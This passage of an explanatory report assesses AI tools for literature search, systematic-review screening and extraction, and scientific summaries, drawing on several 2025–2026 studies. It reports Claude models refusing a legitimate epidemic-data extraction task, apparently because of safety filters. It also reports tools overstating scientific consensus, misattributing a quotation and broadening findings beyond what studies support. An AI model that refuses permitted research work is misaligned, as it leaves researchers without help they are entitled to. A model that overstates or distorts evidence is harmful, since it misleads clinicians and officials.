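Tools also fail on the same questions for reasons other than access. *ScholarQuest* (2026) tested three search agents on 1,111 questions. On 20 of them (under 2%), all three agents failed to find a single correct paper, although they had looked at an average of 895, 613 and 408 candidates. In those cases, a user who tried all three would have had hundreds of papers and no sign that the correct ones were missing.

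Low overlap between two tools' lists of papers is more informative than high overlap. It means each list is probably missing a lot, unless the tools cover different fields. The same is true of two runs of one tool. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared four tools with a librarian's search. The tools' results overlapped little with the librarian's and changed between repeated runs. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on these tools, also reports that Elicit's output has varied between repeated searches.

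A better check uses papers the reader found another way, such as through a colleague's recommendations or a specialist journal's website. If she knows of ten relevant papers and the tool finds four, its recall is probably nearer 40% than 90%. This check can still overestimate recall, because colleagues tend to recommend well-known papers, which are the easiest to find.

### Recognising the articles that matter

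In the second part of the plume study, the team supplied all 102 articles as PDFs, so the tools didn't have to find them. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (which answers only from documents the user uploads) each built a database with one row per article. One of the 17 columns recorded the role the Spanish plume played in the article.

All three tools correctly labelled the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial: 66 for Codex (79%), 65 for NotebookLM (77%) and 34 for Claude Code (40%). The perfect result on the 18 is therefore weak evidence that the tools can tell what matters, since a program that called every article substantial would match it. A reader relying on Codex's labels would have had to look through 84 articles to find the 18 substantial ones, and a reader relying on Claude Code's would have had to look through 52. Codex's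 and NotebookLM's labels agreed with the human ones barely more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.09), and Claude Code's agreed somewhat more often (0.34).

The same tools were very good at quoting. Codex quoted 100 of the articles and Claude Code 101, all word for word, though Claude Code gave three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. Finding an exact quotation containing "Spanish plume" in an article that mentions it once takes less understanding than recognising that the article would be no different without the phrase.

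The team treated the 2025 review's classification as correct, although the line between a passing and a substantial mention is partly a matter of opinion. They used one prompt and recommend more detailed rules. Reviewers in medicine write such rules before they start screening, so the tools may do better there, but a person who asks a tool which papers matter usually hasn't written any.

### What experts thought of the syntheses

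For the third part, the three tools wrote critical syntheses of the 102 articles under ten headings, such as the evidence for where the air comes from. They showed better judgement in choosing what to cite than in labelling the articles. Codex cited 27 articles, including 13 of the 18 substantial ones, while a random 27 would have included about five. NotebookLM cited 41, including 16 of the substantial ones, against about seven by chance. Claude Code cited all 18, but it cited 79 articles in total, and a random 79 would have included about 14.

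Two meteorologists then marked each synthesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written it. One was Schultz, who led the 2025 review. The other was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a specialist in severe storms who had no part in it. Their average marks for accuracy, insight and all five criteria together were:

| Tool | Schultz: accuracy | Schultz: insight | Schultz: overall | Anderson-Frey: accuracy | Anderson-Frey: insight | Anderson-Frey: overall |
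|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, though Schultz's two marks for Claude Code differed by only a tenth of a point. Anderson-Frey called the output "fine, but quite uninsightful". The ranking of the tools is very unreliable because the experts disagreed. Schultz put Claude Code well ahead and Codex last, while Anderson-Frey put Codex slightly ahead. They gave the same mark only 24% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if both had chosen at random among five marks.

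The prompt probably made the tools less likely to go beyond reporting what the articles contained, because it required a source and page for every claim, ruled out outside knowledge and didn't ask for interpretation. A different prompt might have produced syntheses with more interpretation, but perhaps also more mistakes.

All three tools overstated how far the literature agreed, even though the prompt told them not to describe anything as consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" on one point. This may be the tools' most damaging error in the study for an official who wants to know whether scientists agree, and she couldn't find it by looking up a citation.

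Other errors took a specialist to spot. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but under the original 1968 definition it is warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. The tool had repeated a mistake found in several articles in the collection, so checking the claim against its source would not have caught it. NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a 2024 article that doesn't contain it. The sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. None of the three mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, which is central to the dispute over the plume's origin.

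### Suggesting further research

In the fourth part of the study, the tools had to end their syntheses with the gaps that remain in the research. NotebookLM listed four gaps and attributed all of them to the articles. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked, such as a way to decide whether a given event is a Spanish plume, and calculations of where the air came from across many events. Only Claude Code separated the gaps that authors had stated from the ones it had inferred.

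Several of these suggestions are close to the recommendations in the 2025 review, which the tools didn't have during the test. It would be impressive if the tools reached them by reasoning about the articles, but the review came out more than a year before the test, so the models may have learned from it in training. Schultz also complained that all three tools raised questions much broader than the Spanish plume, such as modelling small-scale cloud processes. He rated Claude Code's suggestions highest and NotebookLM's lowest, while Anderson-Frey saw little difference between the three sets.

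## Can AI carry out a whole systematic review?

Systematic reviews should suit AI better than open-ended literature searches because they follow a fixed protocol. They would also benefit a lot from being faster. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an average review takes about 67 weeks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*.

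Language models can now do most steps of a systematic review, and in some tests they did better than people. But the two most ambitious systems, AgentSLR and otto-SR, still need people for part of the work, and other tools have done much worse.

### What an error costs at each stage

A systematic review starts with a search, which a librarian often builds from long lists of synonyms and runs in several databases. Any study the search misses is left out of the review. AI tools have mostly done badly at searching. Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, summarises 18 studies that compared such tools with searches built by people. The tools' median recall (the share of relevant studies they found) was 17%, ranging from 0% to 97%. The studies date from before October 2025, so newer tools may do better.

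The next step is screening, first of titles and abstracts and then of full texts. Rejecting a relevant study is again the more serious mistake. Evaluators report sensitivity, or recall, along with specificity, the share of irrelevant studies that the screener correctly rejects.

In data extraction, reviewers copy each study's results and details into a table. An error here can distort the review's conclusion, but anyone who opens the study can find and correct it.

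Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, for example by asking whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A mistake here can make a weak trial count as much as a strong one, and it is harder to spot than a wrong number because experts often disagree about these judgements.

Finally, the reviewers may pool the results in a meta-analysis. In the simplest kind, each study is weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how uncertain its result is. Suppose three trials find that a drug lowers the risk of death by 10, 12 and 2 percentage points, with standard errors of 4, 4 and 2. The last trial counts four times as much as each of the others, so the pooled result is (10 + 12 + 4 × 2) / 6 = 5 percentage points.

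If screening misses the last trial, the pooled result rises to 11 points. If extraction records the standard error of the 10-point trial as 1 instead of 4, the pooled result is 8.6 points. Ordinary statistical software does this arithmetic reliably, so the serious errors mostly come from the earlier stages.

### AgentSLR and the nine pathogens

AgentSLR is an open-source program built by researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere. In *AgentSLR*, Padarha, Kearns and colleagues (2026) used it to produce reviews of nine pathogens that the World Health Organization considers epidemic threats, including the Ebola, Zika and Nipah viruses. They compared its work with that of the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group, which is reviewing the same pathogens by hand and has published five of the nine reviews. Several members of the group also co-wrote the AgentSLR paper.

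The program searches three databases, downloads the papers that are free to read and converts them to text. A language model then screens them and fills in forms on three kinds of data: epidemiological quantities such as incubation periods, mathematical models of how the disease spreads, and past outbreaks. Ordinary code produces the statistics and charts, and the model writes a report and revises it five times.

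Padarha and colleagues tested screening on seven pathogens and extraction on four. The program could download only about 27% of the papers the human group had considered, and the tests covered only those papers. Each test also started from the human group's correct answers for the earlier stages. The scores therefore don't reflect the papers the program couldn't get or any errors carried over from one stage to the next.

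Padarha and colleagues report a recall of 0.81 when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did all the screening, but the real share of relevant papers it kept is probably lower. For one screening method on Ebola papers, they report a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.72. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so the score should be 0.78.

The numbers make sense if each is an average of two scores, the share of relevant papers the model kept and the share of irrelevant papers it rejected. If the model rejected 95% of the irrelevant papers, an average of 0.81 would mean it kept only 67% of the relevant ones.

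When people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts, recall rose to 0.92. When the model read every full text without screening abstracts first, recall was 0.89, but the model let in more irrelevant papers and took 2.3 times as long. Much of the loss in recall therefore happens when the model judges papers by their abstracts.

Extraction was harder. None of the five models evaluated (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) had an average F1 above 0.67 for filling in individual fields. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, probably because epidemic vocabulary triggered their safety filters. Paying more didn't reliably improve results. GPT-5.2 cost about $1,348 per pathogen and averaged 0.69 over all the stages, while gpt-oss-120b cost about $14 and averaged 0.70. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average, 0.74, at $277 per pathogen.

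Six epidemiologists then checked samples of what gpt-oss-120b had extracted. They judged that 66% of the epidemiological quantities, 61% of the outbreaks and only 40% of the transmission models were relevant. Within the extracted records, 77% to 83% of the fields were correct. They also rated the program from 1 to 7, where 4 meant usable with moderate supervision. It averaged 4.2 for quantities, 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for transmission models.

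The program repeatedly treated results that a paper cited from earlier work as the paper's own findings, which could cause a meta-analysis to count the earlier study twice. It also confused the attack rate, the share of a population that falls ill, with seroprevalence, the share whose blood contains antibodies.

Padarha and colleagues didn't evaluate pooling or the finished reports. The report on Ebola outbreaks contains 1,104 records from 490 publications and goes back to 1967. Ebola has caused only a few dozen known outbreaks, so many of the records must describe the same outbreaks. Scientists first identified Ebola in 1976, so the 1967 date probably refers to the related Marburg virus, whose first known outbreak was that year.

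### Twenty times faster, or 58?

The first version of the AgentSLR paper reports a reduction from about seven weeks to 20 hours, a 58-fold speed-up. This figure compares calendar time, including the nights when people weren't working, since seven weeks is 1,176 hours (7 × 168) and 1,176 / 20 is about 59.

The estimate is 385 hours of human labour, or 48.1 eight-hour days. In working hours, the ratio is 385 / 20, or about 19. Seven weeks is also too short for one person, who would need nearly ten weeks to work 48 days at five days a week. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (3 December 2026) reports that a paper from Oxford and Imperial found AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster. This almost certainly refers to AgentSLR and its ratio in working hours.

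The figure of 385 hours is rough. It relies on one research associate from the human group, who estimated 45 seconds per abstract, four minutes per full text and 30 minutes per extraction. The group has two people screen every paper, but the calculation seems to count only one person's time. Counting both would bring the total to about 573 hours and the ratio to about 29.

However, the 20 hours include no human checking. Spending ten minutes checking the data from each of the 395 papers that reach extraction would add about 66 hours. The later version of the paper describes the speed-up as "conditional efficiency rather than evidence of expert replacement".

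Only nine of the 222 studies of AI tools that Harasgama and colleagues reviewed reported time or workload. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* (November 2026), Pandey, Sood and colleagues tested commercial platforms and found time savings of 33% to 47% compared with review by two people. These savings are far smaller than AgentSLR's.

### otto-SR's results against people

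The strongest results in AI's favour come from otto-SR, a project led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. It uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, according to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The user uploads the search results, so otto-SR doesn't do the search itself, the stage at which AI has been weakest.

In the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues tested screening on 32,357 search results from five published reviews. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 papers, 40 of them relevant, otto-SR would keep 39 relevant papers and 209 irrelevant ones, while the researchers would keep 33 and 189.

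Screening was scored against the decisions the original review teams made after reading the full texts. The human score therefore measures how well other researchers reproduced those decisions, and the original teams might have done better. If an original team wrongly left out a study, anyone who included it was marked wrong.

For extraction, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate on 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. Cao and colleagues took more care over the correct answers for this task, starting from the original reviews' data and having them adjudicated by people who didn't know where each answer came from.

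They also used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its reviews of medical evidence. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews. Two people checked every discrepancy. In two reviews a result became statistically significant, and in a third a result stopped being significant, so a quarter of the reviews changed in a way that could matter to a doctor.

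At a conference in May 2026, Cao said the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods, and called the performance "superhuman". According to the preprint's abstract, which doesn't use that word, the updated meta-analyses used data that people had verified. Outsiders can't easily test Cao's claim because, according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, the developers haven't released otto-SR to the public.

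### A comparison that people won

Sollini, Pini and colleagues (December 2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*. They had published a review of 18 studies on a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer, and they asked six chatbots to do the same work in February and April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most studies, 13 of the 18, and added no wrong ones. ChatGPT found nine, and Claude couldn't search the database at all.

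The team then gave the chatbots the 18 studies to extract data from. DeepSeek R1 filled in 93.4% of the 198 table entries correctly, and ChatGPT 50%. A customised version of ChatGPT agreed with the team on risk of bias for 10 of the 18 studies. None of the chatbots wrote a satisfactory review article, even when given the team's own data and charts.

DeepSeek scored 93.4%, almost the same as otto-SR's 93.1%. The two papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because of how they scored people. Cao's team checked human researchers against an adjudicated standard and found them 79.7% accurate. Sollini's team used its own published review as the answer key, so its human researchers couldn't score less than 100%. Its comparison shows how closely a chatbot could reproduce that review, but not how often the team was wrong.

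Pandey's comparison of ten commercial platforms also used human reviews as the standard, three of them. The range was enormous:

| Test | Task | AI | People | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | Screening, sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% | Original reviewers' final decisions |
| otto-SR | Extraction, accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% | Original data after blind adjudication |
| Sollini and colleagues | Finding the studies | 0 to 13 of 18 | All 18, by definition | The team's own review |
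| Sollini and colleagues | Extraction, accuracy | 43% to 93% | 100%, by definition | The team's own review |
| Pandey and colleagues | Abstract screening, sensitivity | 46% to 100% | 100%, by definition | Three human-led reviews |
| Pandey and colleagues | Full-text screening, sensitivity | 47% to 98% | 100%, by definition | Three human-led reviews |
| Pandey and colleagues | Extraction, accuracy | 30% to 81% | 100%, by definition | Three human-led reviews |

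A platform with 46% sensitivity would miss more than half the relevant studies before anyone read them. Pandey and colleagues also found that the platforms let through many irrelevant studies, which people then had to remove.

### Why the results differ so much

A narrow task with written rules is much easier than an open request. otto-SR was given a finished set of search results, whereas Sollini's chatbots had to find the papers themselves, and the team used simple prompts to imitate users without special training. Both tests are realistic, but the first is closer to how a professional review team works and the second to how a doctor with a chatbot subscription does.

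Results also depend on the model version. Google's model found none of Sollini's 18 studies in February 2025, and its successor found 13 in April. But some of the variation is chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was used in both rounds of extraction, and its share of correct entries fell from 92% to 82%.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of relevant and irrelevant papers in the test. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, a study of 23 Cochrane reviews, first tested several models on a balanced set of 800 abstracts, where the best precision was 93%. On 119,695 real search results, most of them irrelevant, the best combinations of model and prompt had a precision of between 0.4% and 9.6%. At 0.4%, a reviewer would read 250 papers for each relevant one.

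Published reviews are also an unreliable test, because their answers may be in the model's training data or the model may find them online. Sollini's team had to drop Grok from the extraction task because it found their published article online and presented the article's table.

Developers can also leak answers by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the test papers. The usual safeguard is to lock the test set before tuning the prompts. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 evaluations covering 440 tasks in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), and found this safeguard reported for only one task. Some researchers may have locked their test sets without mentioning it. Still, readers can't tell which high scores would hold up on a new review, although researchers claimed readiness for practical use in 47.5% of tasks.

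One way round the problem is to test a tool in ongoing reviews, whose answers haven't been published yet. *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* did this in six reviews with 9,341 data elements. Claude models extracted the data and a person checked it, and together they were 91.0% accurate. Most review teams would also use such a tool this way.

### What Cochrane and its partners advise

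In November 2025, Cochrane and three other large organisations in the field (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) published a joint position called RAISE, short for Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis. It allows reviewers to use AI, but they remain responsible for the result and must test a tool rigorously before using it in a review. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and an author of the statement, told The New Republic that reviewers need to validate a tool in the specific review where they plan to use it. She doesn't think the evidence supports a general roll-out of any of the tools.

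Farhad Shokraneh, who researches systematic reviews at Oxford and Bristol, objects that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it". A reviewer could screen some papers by hand and check whether the tool finds the same relevant ones, but one difficulty is that many reviews contain too few relevant studies for a reliable test. If a tool found all 18 studies in a review like Sollini's, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 85%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that its sensitivity was at least 95%, the tool would have to find 59 relevant studies without missing one.

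### Reviews that stay up to date

A living review is a systematic review that its authors update as new studies appear. Living reviews are the strongest reason to think that AI could keep people current, because the authors have already made the difficult decisions about the question, the search and which studies to include. The tool only has to apply those decisions to the latest papers.

A living review also makes the RAISE requirement easier to meet. The team already has decisions on hundreds or thousands of papers, so it can test the tool on those before using it on new ones. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), a study of screening for one such review, found that the model kept every study that the reviewers eventually included. It estimated that the model would cut screening work for updates by about 80%. Extraction remained a problem when study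 details were complicated or formats were inconsistent.

AI saves the most time on broad topics. At 45 seconds per abstract, one person could screen 100 new search results a month in 75 minutes, so AI would save little time on a narrow review. For Ebola, however, the human group had 11,605 papers to screen. Padarha and colleagues argue that AI could make routine updates feasible for pathogens with this much research. Their prototype shows each entry next to the passage it came from, and experts accept, correct or reject it. The team plans to try it on reviews of Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever.

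Missed studies would still build up. If 24 relevant studies appeared each year, a tool with 95% sensitivity would miss about one of them, and a tool with 67% sensitivity would miss about eight. Nobody would notice unless someone screened a sample of the rejected papers by hand. The vendor may also replace the model, and the team would then have to test the tool again. Padarha and colleagues recommend models that a team can download and run itself, partly because the version then stays fixed.

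A living review covers only the question in its protocol. A doctor who follows one on an established cancer drug would hear about each new trial of that drug, but not about a better drug from another class unless somebody changed the protocol or started another review.

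## Do AI summaries and explainers keep a study's limits?

Readers often want to know about a single new paper, so they ask a chatbot to summarise it or open an AI-written explainer. The tool already has the right paper, so search errors aren't a concern. The most common problem is overgeneralisation, or stating a finding more broadly than the study supports.

Suppose a hospital gives 60 night-shift nurses 20 minutes of bright light before each shift for four weeks, while another 60 work as usual. In a test at 4 a.m., the nurses who had the light react 8% faster, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 15%. A summary might shorten this to "Bright light makes shift workers more alert", and a second summary, made from the first, to "Employers should install bright lights". Neither sentence contains a wrong number, but the first applies a result about night-shift nurses to all shift workers and treats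 faster reactions in one test as general alertness, and the second turns a four-week result into advice.

### What happened in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like these in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. Coders marked each text's conclusions as restricted or broad. A conclusion counted as broad if it stated a result in the present tense, recommended an action, or was a generic (a claim about a whole category with no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events").

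Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
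| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The best-known result is that ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Each figure is the total number of broad summaries minus the 20 abstracts, out of 100, that were already broad. The lowest is DeepSeek's with the plain prompt (46 − 20), and the highest is LLaMA's with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20). These figures understate the problem slightly because only 80 abstracts could be broadened. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA broadened 73 of those 80, or 91%.

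Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder if telling a model to avoid inaccuracy backfires in the way that telling a person not to think of a pink elephant does, but they haven't tested that. They also tried only one wording, and the overall effect was only just significant by their threshold (p = 0.020, against a limit of 0.025). It is safer to conclude that asking for accuracy doesn't prevent overly broad summaries than that it always makes them broader.

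Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, helped more. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, but many chat websites don't let users change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts. With only 100 abstracts, a doubling can fall short of statistical significance.

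### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Specialists had already summarised the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare models with people. Compared with the specialists' summaries, the models' summaries had an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad conclusions. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities.

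The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had broad conclusions (an invented figure), the odds of a broad conclusion would be 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. With an odds ratio of 4.85, the odds for the models' summaries would be 2.08, which means 68% of them would have broad conclusions, a little over twice the specialists' share. If the specialists' share were only 10%, the models' share would be 35%, or three and a half times as high.

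The odds ratio of 4.85 also combines models that behaved very differently. Converting the paper's coefficients gives odds ratios against the specialists of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but they were written by experts for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a university press office might exaggerate more.

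### Is a change of tense an error?

The scoring is cruder than it appears, because the headline rates mostly reflect a change of tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of the changes for the four older models, the number of newly broad summaries exactly equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, in all eight combinations of model and prompt. The numbers match because a generic is in the present tense by definition.

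Some of those changes look harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT's summary said that it does not significantly increase them. Other changes matter a great deal. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide effective and safe for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial had compared two weekly doses with a placebo over 26 weeks and found no effect on body mass index. A doctor would want to know those details, but both summaries count the same in the score.

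*AI Overgeneralizes Science*, by Grawitch, calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but is sceptical of its conclusions, and there is a good case for that scepticism. Every summary leaves something out, and someone deciding whether to open a paper may lose nothing when a summary changes the past tense to the present. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared each summary only with its source and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

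Still, readers take findings stated in the present tense to apply more widely. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings to 192 lay people, none with more than a bachelor's degree, and to 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each finding appeared as a present-tense generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on a five-point scale how widely each finding applied and how credible it was.

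On average, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points compared with generic wording, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. The past tense made findings very slightly more credible, by 0.05 points, while hedging made them less credible by 0.14. Writers therefore seem to lose no credibility by reporting what a study found instead of presenting it as a general truth.

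Scientists interpreted the generic statements more narrowly than lay people did, by 0.32 points among psychologists and 0.48 points among biomedical researchers. A researcher who writes that statins reduce cardiovascular events may have particular patients in mind, while the public takes the claim to apply to nearly everyone.

Peters and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Both models rated the generics as more widely applicable than lay people did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as much more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69. Fifty runs of one model aren't equivalent to answers from fifty people, and the ratings don't show that a model believes anything. The study also asked how best to word a significant finding of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% the bare generic. DeepSeek mostly agreed with them, but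 ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its runs, on the grounds that hedging can "dilute the message".

Words for risk cause a similar problem. On European drug labels, "common" can describe a side effect that one patient in 20 gets, and "rare" means at most one in 1,000. Patients often misjudge such words, and language models make the misunderstanding worse, according to Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026). Explainers can avoid this problem by giving the number.

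### Are the models of 2026 better?

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on newer models, though it tests summaries more broadly. It compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, on material ranging from popular science and news to European law. Crowd workers who didn't know which summary was which ranked the human one above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time.

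Human-written summaries scored higher than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of five, but lower on coherence. Their lead on the first two measures grew when Liu and colleagues commissioned new summaries that no model could have seen in training.

In the popular science texts, human writers scored below the average of the five models when the checkers accepted only claims that appeared in the source paper, because people add background that the paper doesn't contain. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside sources. So a science writer who explains an unfamiliar term can look less faithful than a model that paraphrases the abstract. Liu's team also didn't count dropped conditions, so their results can't show whether the 2026 models broaden conclusions as often as ChatGPT-4o did.

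*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts on single papers about microbes and cancer. The models' long answers contained no inventions or distortions. They left out 67 and 68 points, respectively, that the experts had included, but made 62 and 51 correct points that the experts had not. Most of the omissions were minor. The more serious ones concerned methods, where a reader would look for a study's limits.

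These results fit a pattern in which stronger models rarely make things up about a paper they have been given, but still differ from experts over what to keep.

### Longer explainers

A longer text has room for a study's limits but won't necessarily include them. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* describes how, in December 2023, the press office of the journal *Science* set out to test whether ChatGPT Plus could write in its house style and concluded that it couldn't. The format was a news brief of 250 to 350 words, Abigail Eisenstadt of the press team told the podcast Grammar Girl.

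Science journalists gave ChatGPT's briefs of scientific papers an average of 2.26 out of 5 for whether they could blend in with the team's own work and 2.14 for how compelling they were, according to Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, an excerpt from an Ars Technica report. The journalists awarded 30 ones and gave a five to only one brief. They also complained that ChatGPT confused correlation with causation.

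The scores measure style more than accuracy, and the writers were grading a tool that could replace them. The models behind ChatGPT Plus at the time are also long out of date. The complaint about causation is more useful than the scores, because a causal claim that a study can't support is a kind of overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee's coders weren't looking for.

Journalists who tested AI tools on meeting transcripts recommend them for short summaries in CJR's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism*, but warn that summaries of around 500 words may lack important facts. They may trust the longer ones less partly because readers expect a long summary to be complete, and so are less likely to notice its gaps. For papers, *Not too long do read* reports that a model's short summary can be harder to read than the abstract it replaces.

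People who know a paper well are best placed to notice what a summary has lost. Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, found the AI summaries in a computing society's digital library poor on his own work but useful in neighbouring fields. He likens this to the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, in which readers notice a newspaper's mistakes about their own subject but trust its coverage of others. The summaries he found useful may be just as poor. Parkinson (2026), in *Writing science that humans and machines can read*, proposes having a model draft a structured summary of each paper, including its limitations, for the authors to correct.

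### Explainers as podcasts

Google's NotebookLM has also been able to turn a user's documents into podcasts since September 2024. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) reports that most research articles about the feature warmly recommend it for teaching or informing patients, though some warn of errors.

Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, measured how closely AI-written podcast scripts keep to their source. They had five models turn about 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents into conversations between a host and an expert. GPT-4o then scored every turn from 1 (unsupported by the document) to 5 (faithful). GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average, 3.89, but their lead over Qwen2.5-32B's, at 3.75, may reflect the judge's bias toward its own style.

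These were not the newest models, and NotebookLM appears only as an example. Its podcast on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. This is true, but audio has no footnotes to separate the paper from the commentary, so a listener could come away thinking that the paper discusses ChatGPT.

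Dutta and colleagues also trained a small model to flag unsupported turns so that the main model could rewrite them before the conversation went on, which raised the scores. But this method only catches things a podcast adds. If the expert reports a drug's benefit correctly but never mentions that the trial lasted 26 weeks, every turn can score 5. The team separately scored how much of each document the script covered, and left improving that coverage to future work.

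In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, pharmacy students who had already presented on a topic identified weaknesses in an AI podcast about it, but ordinary listeners choose a podcast because they haven't done that preparation.

### Reporting what a summary removed

Spitale and Germani (2026) propose in their *eLife* essay, *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, that AI tools report how much their summaries leave out and whether readers can recover it. The title refers to Douglas Adams's joke about a computer that gives 42 as the answer to the ultimate question, after everyone has forgotten the question.

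One model defines the value of a summary of length L as V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L). R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can act on the summary, and C is the attention it takes to read. U stays near 1 as long as the summary includes the conditions that make its claims valid, and drops sharply below some length L*.

Suppose a reader reconstructs 60% of a paper from a 250-word summary that takes one minute to read, and 20% from a 50-word summary that takes a fifth of a minute. If both are usable, their values are 0.6 and 1.0, so the shorter one is better. But if the shorter one omits the dose and the patients, and U falls to 0.1, its value drops to 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured U or L*, so the formula is more a way to state the argument than to predict anything.

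How long a summary needs to be depends on what the reader is doing. A few words are enough to decide whether a paper deserves a closer look, but not to write a clinical guideline. Spitale and Germani worry most about a good summary that someone saves for one purpose and later uses for another. They say nobody has tracked an AI summary being reused this way. Their evidence is a 2009 study of citations, from before language models, in which distorted versions of one claim appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

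They suggest publishing three figures with each summary:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that have a link to a source.
- **Depth** is the effort it takes to get from the claim to the passage behind it.
- **Warrant** is whether that passage supports the claim, the same property that the citation benchmarks test.

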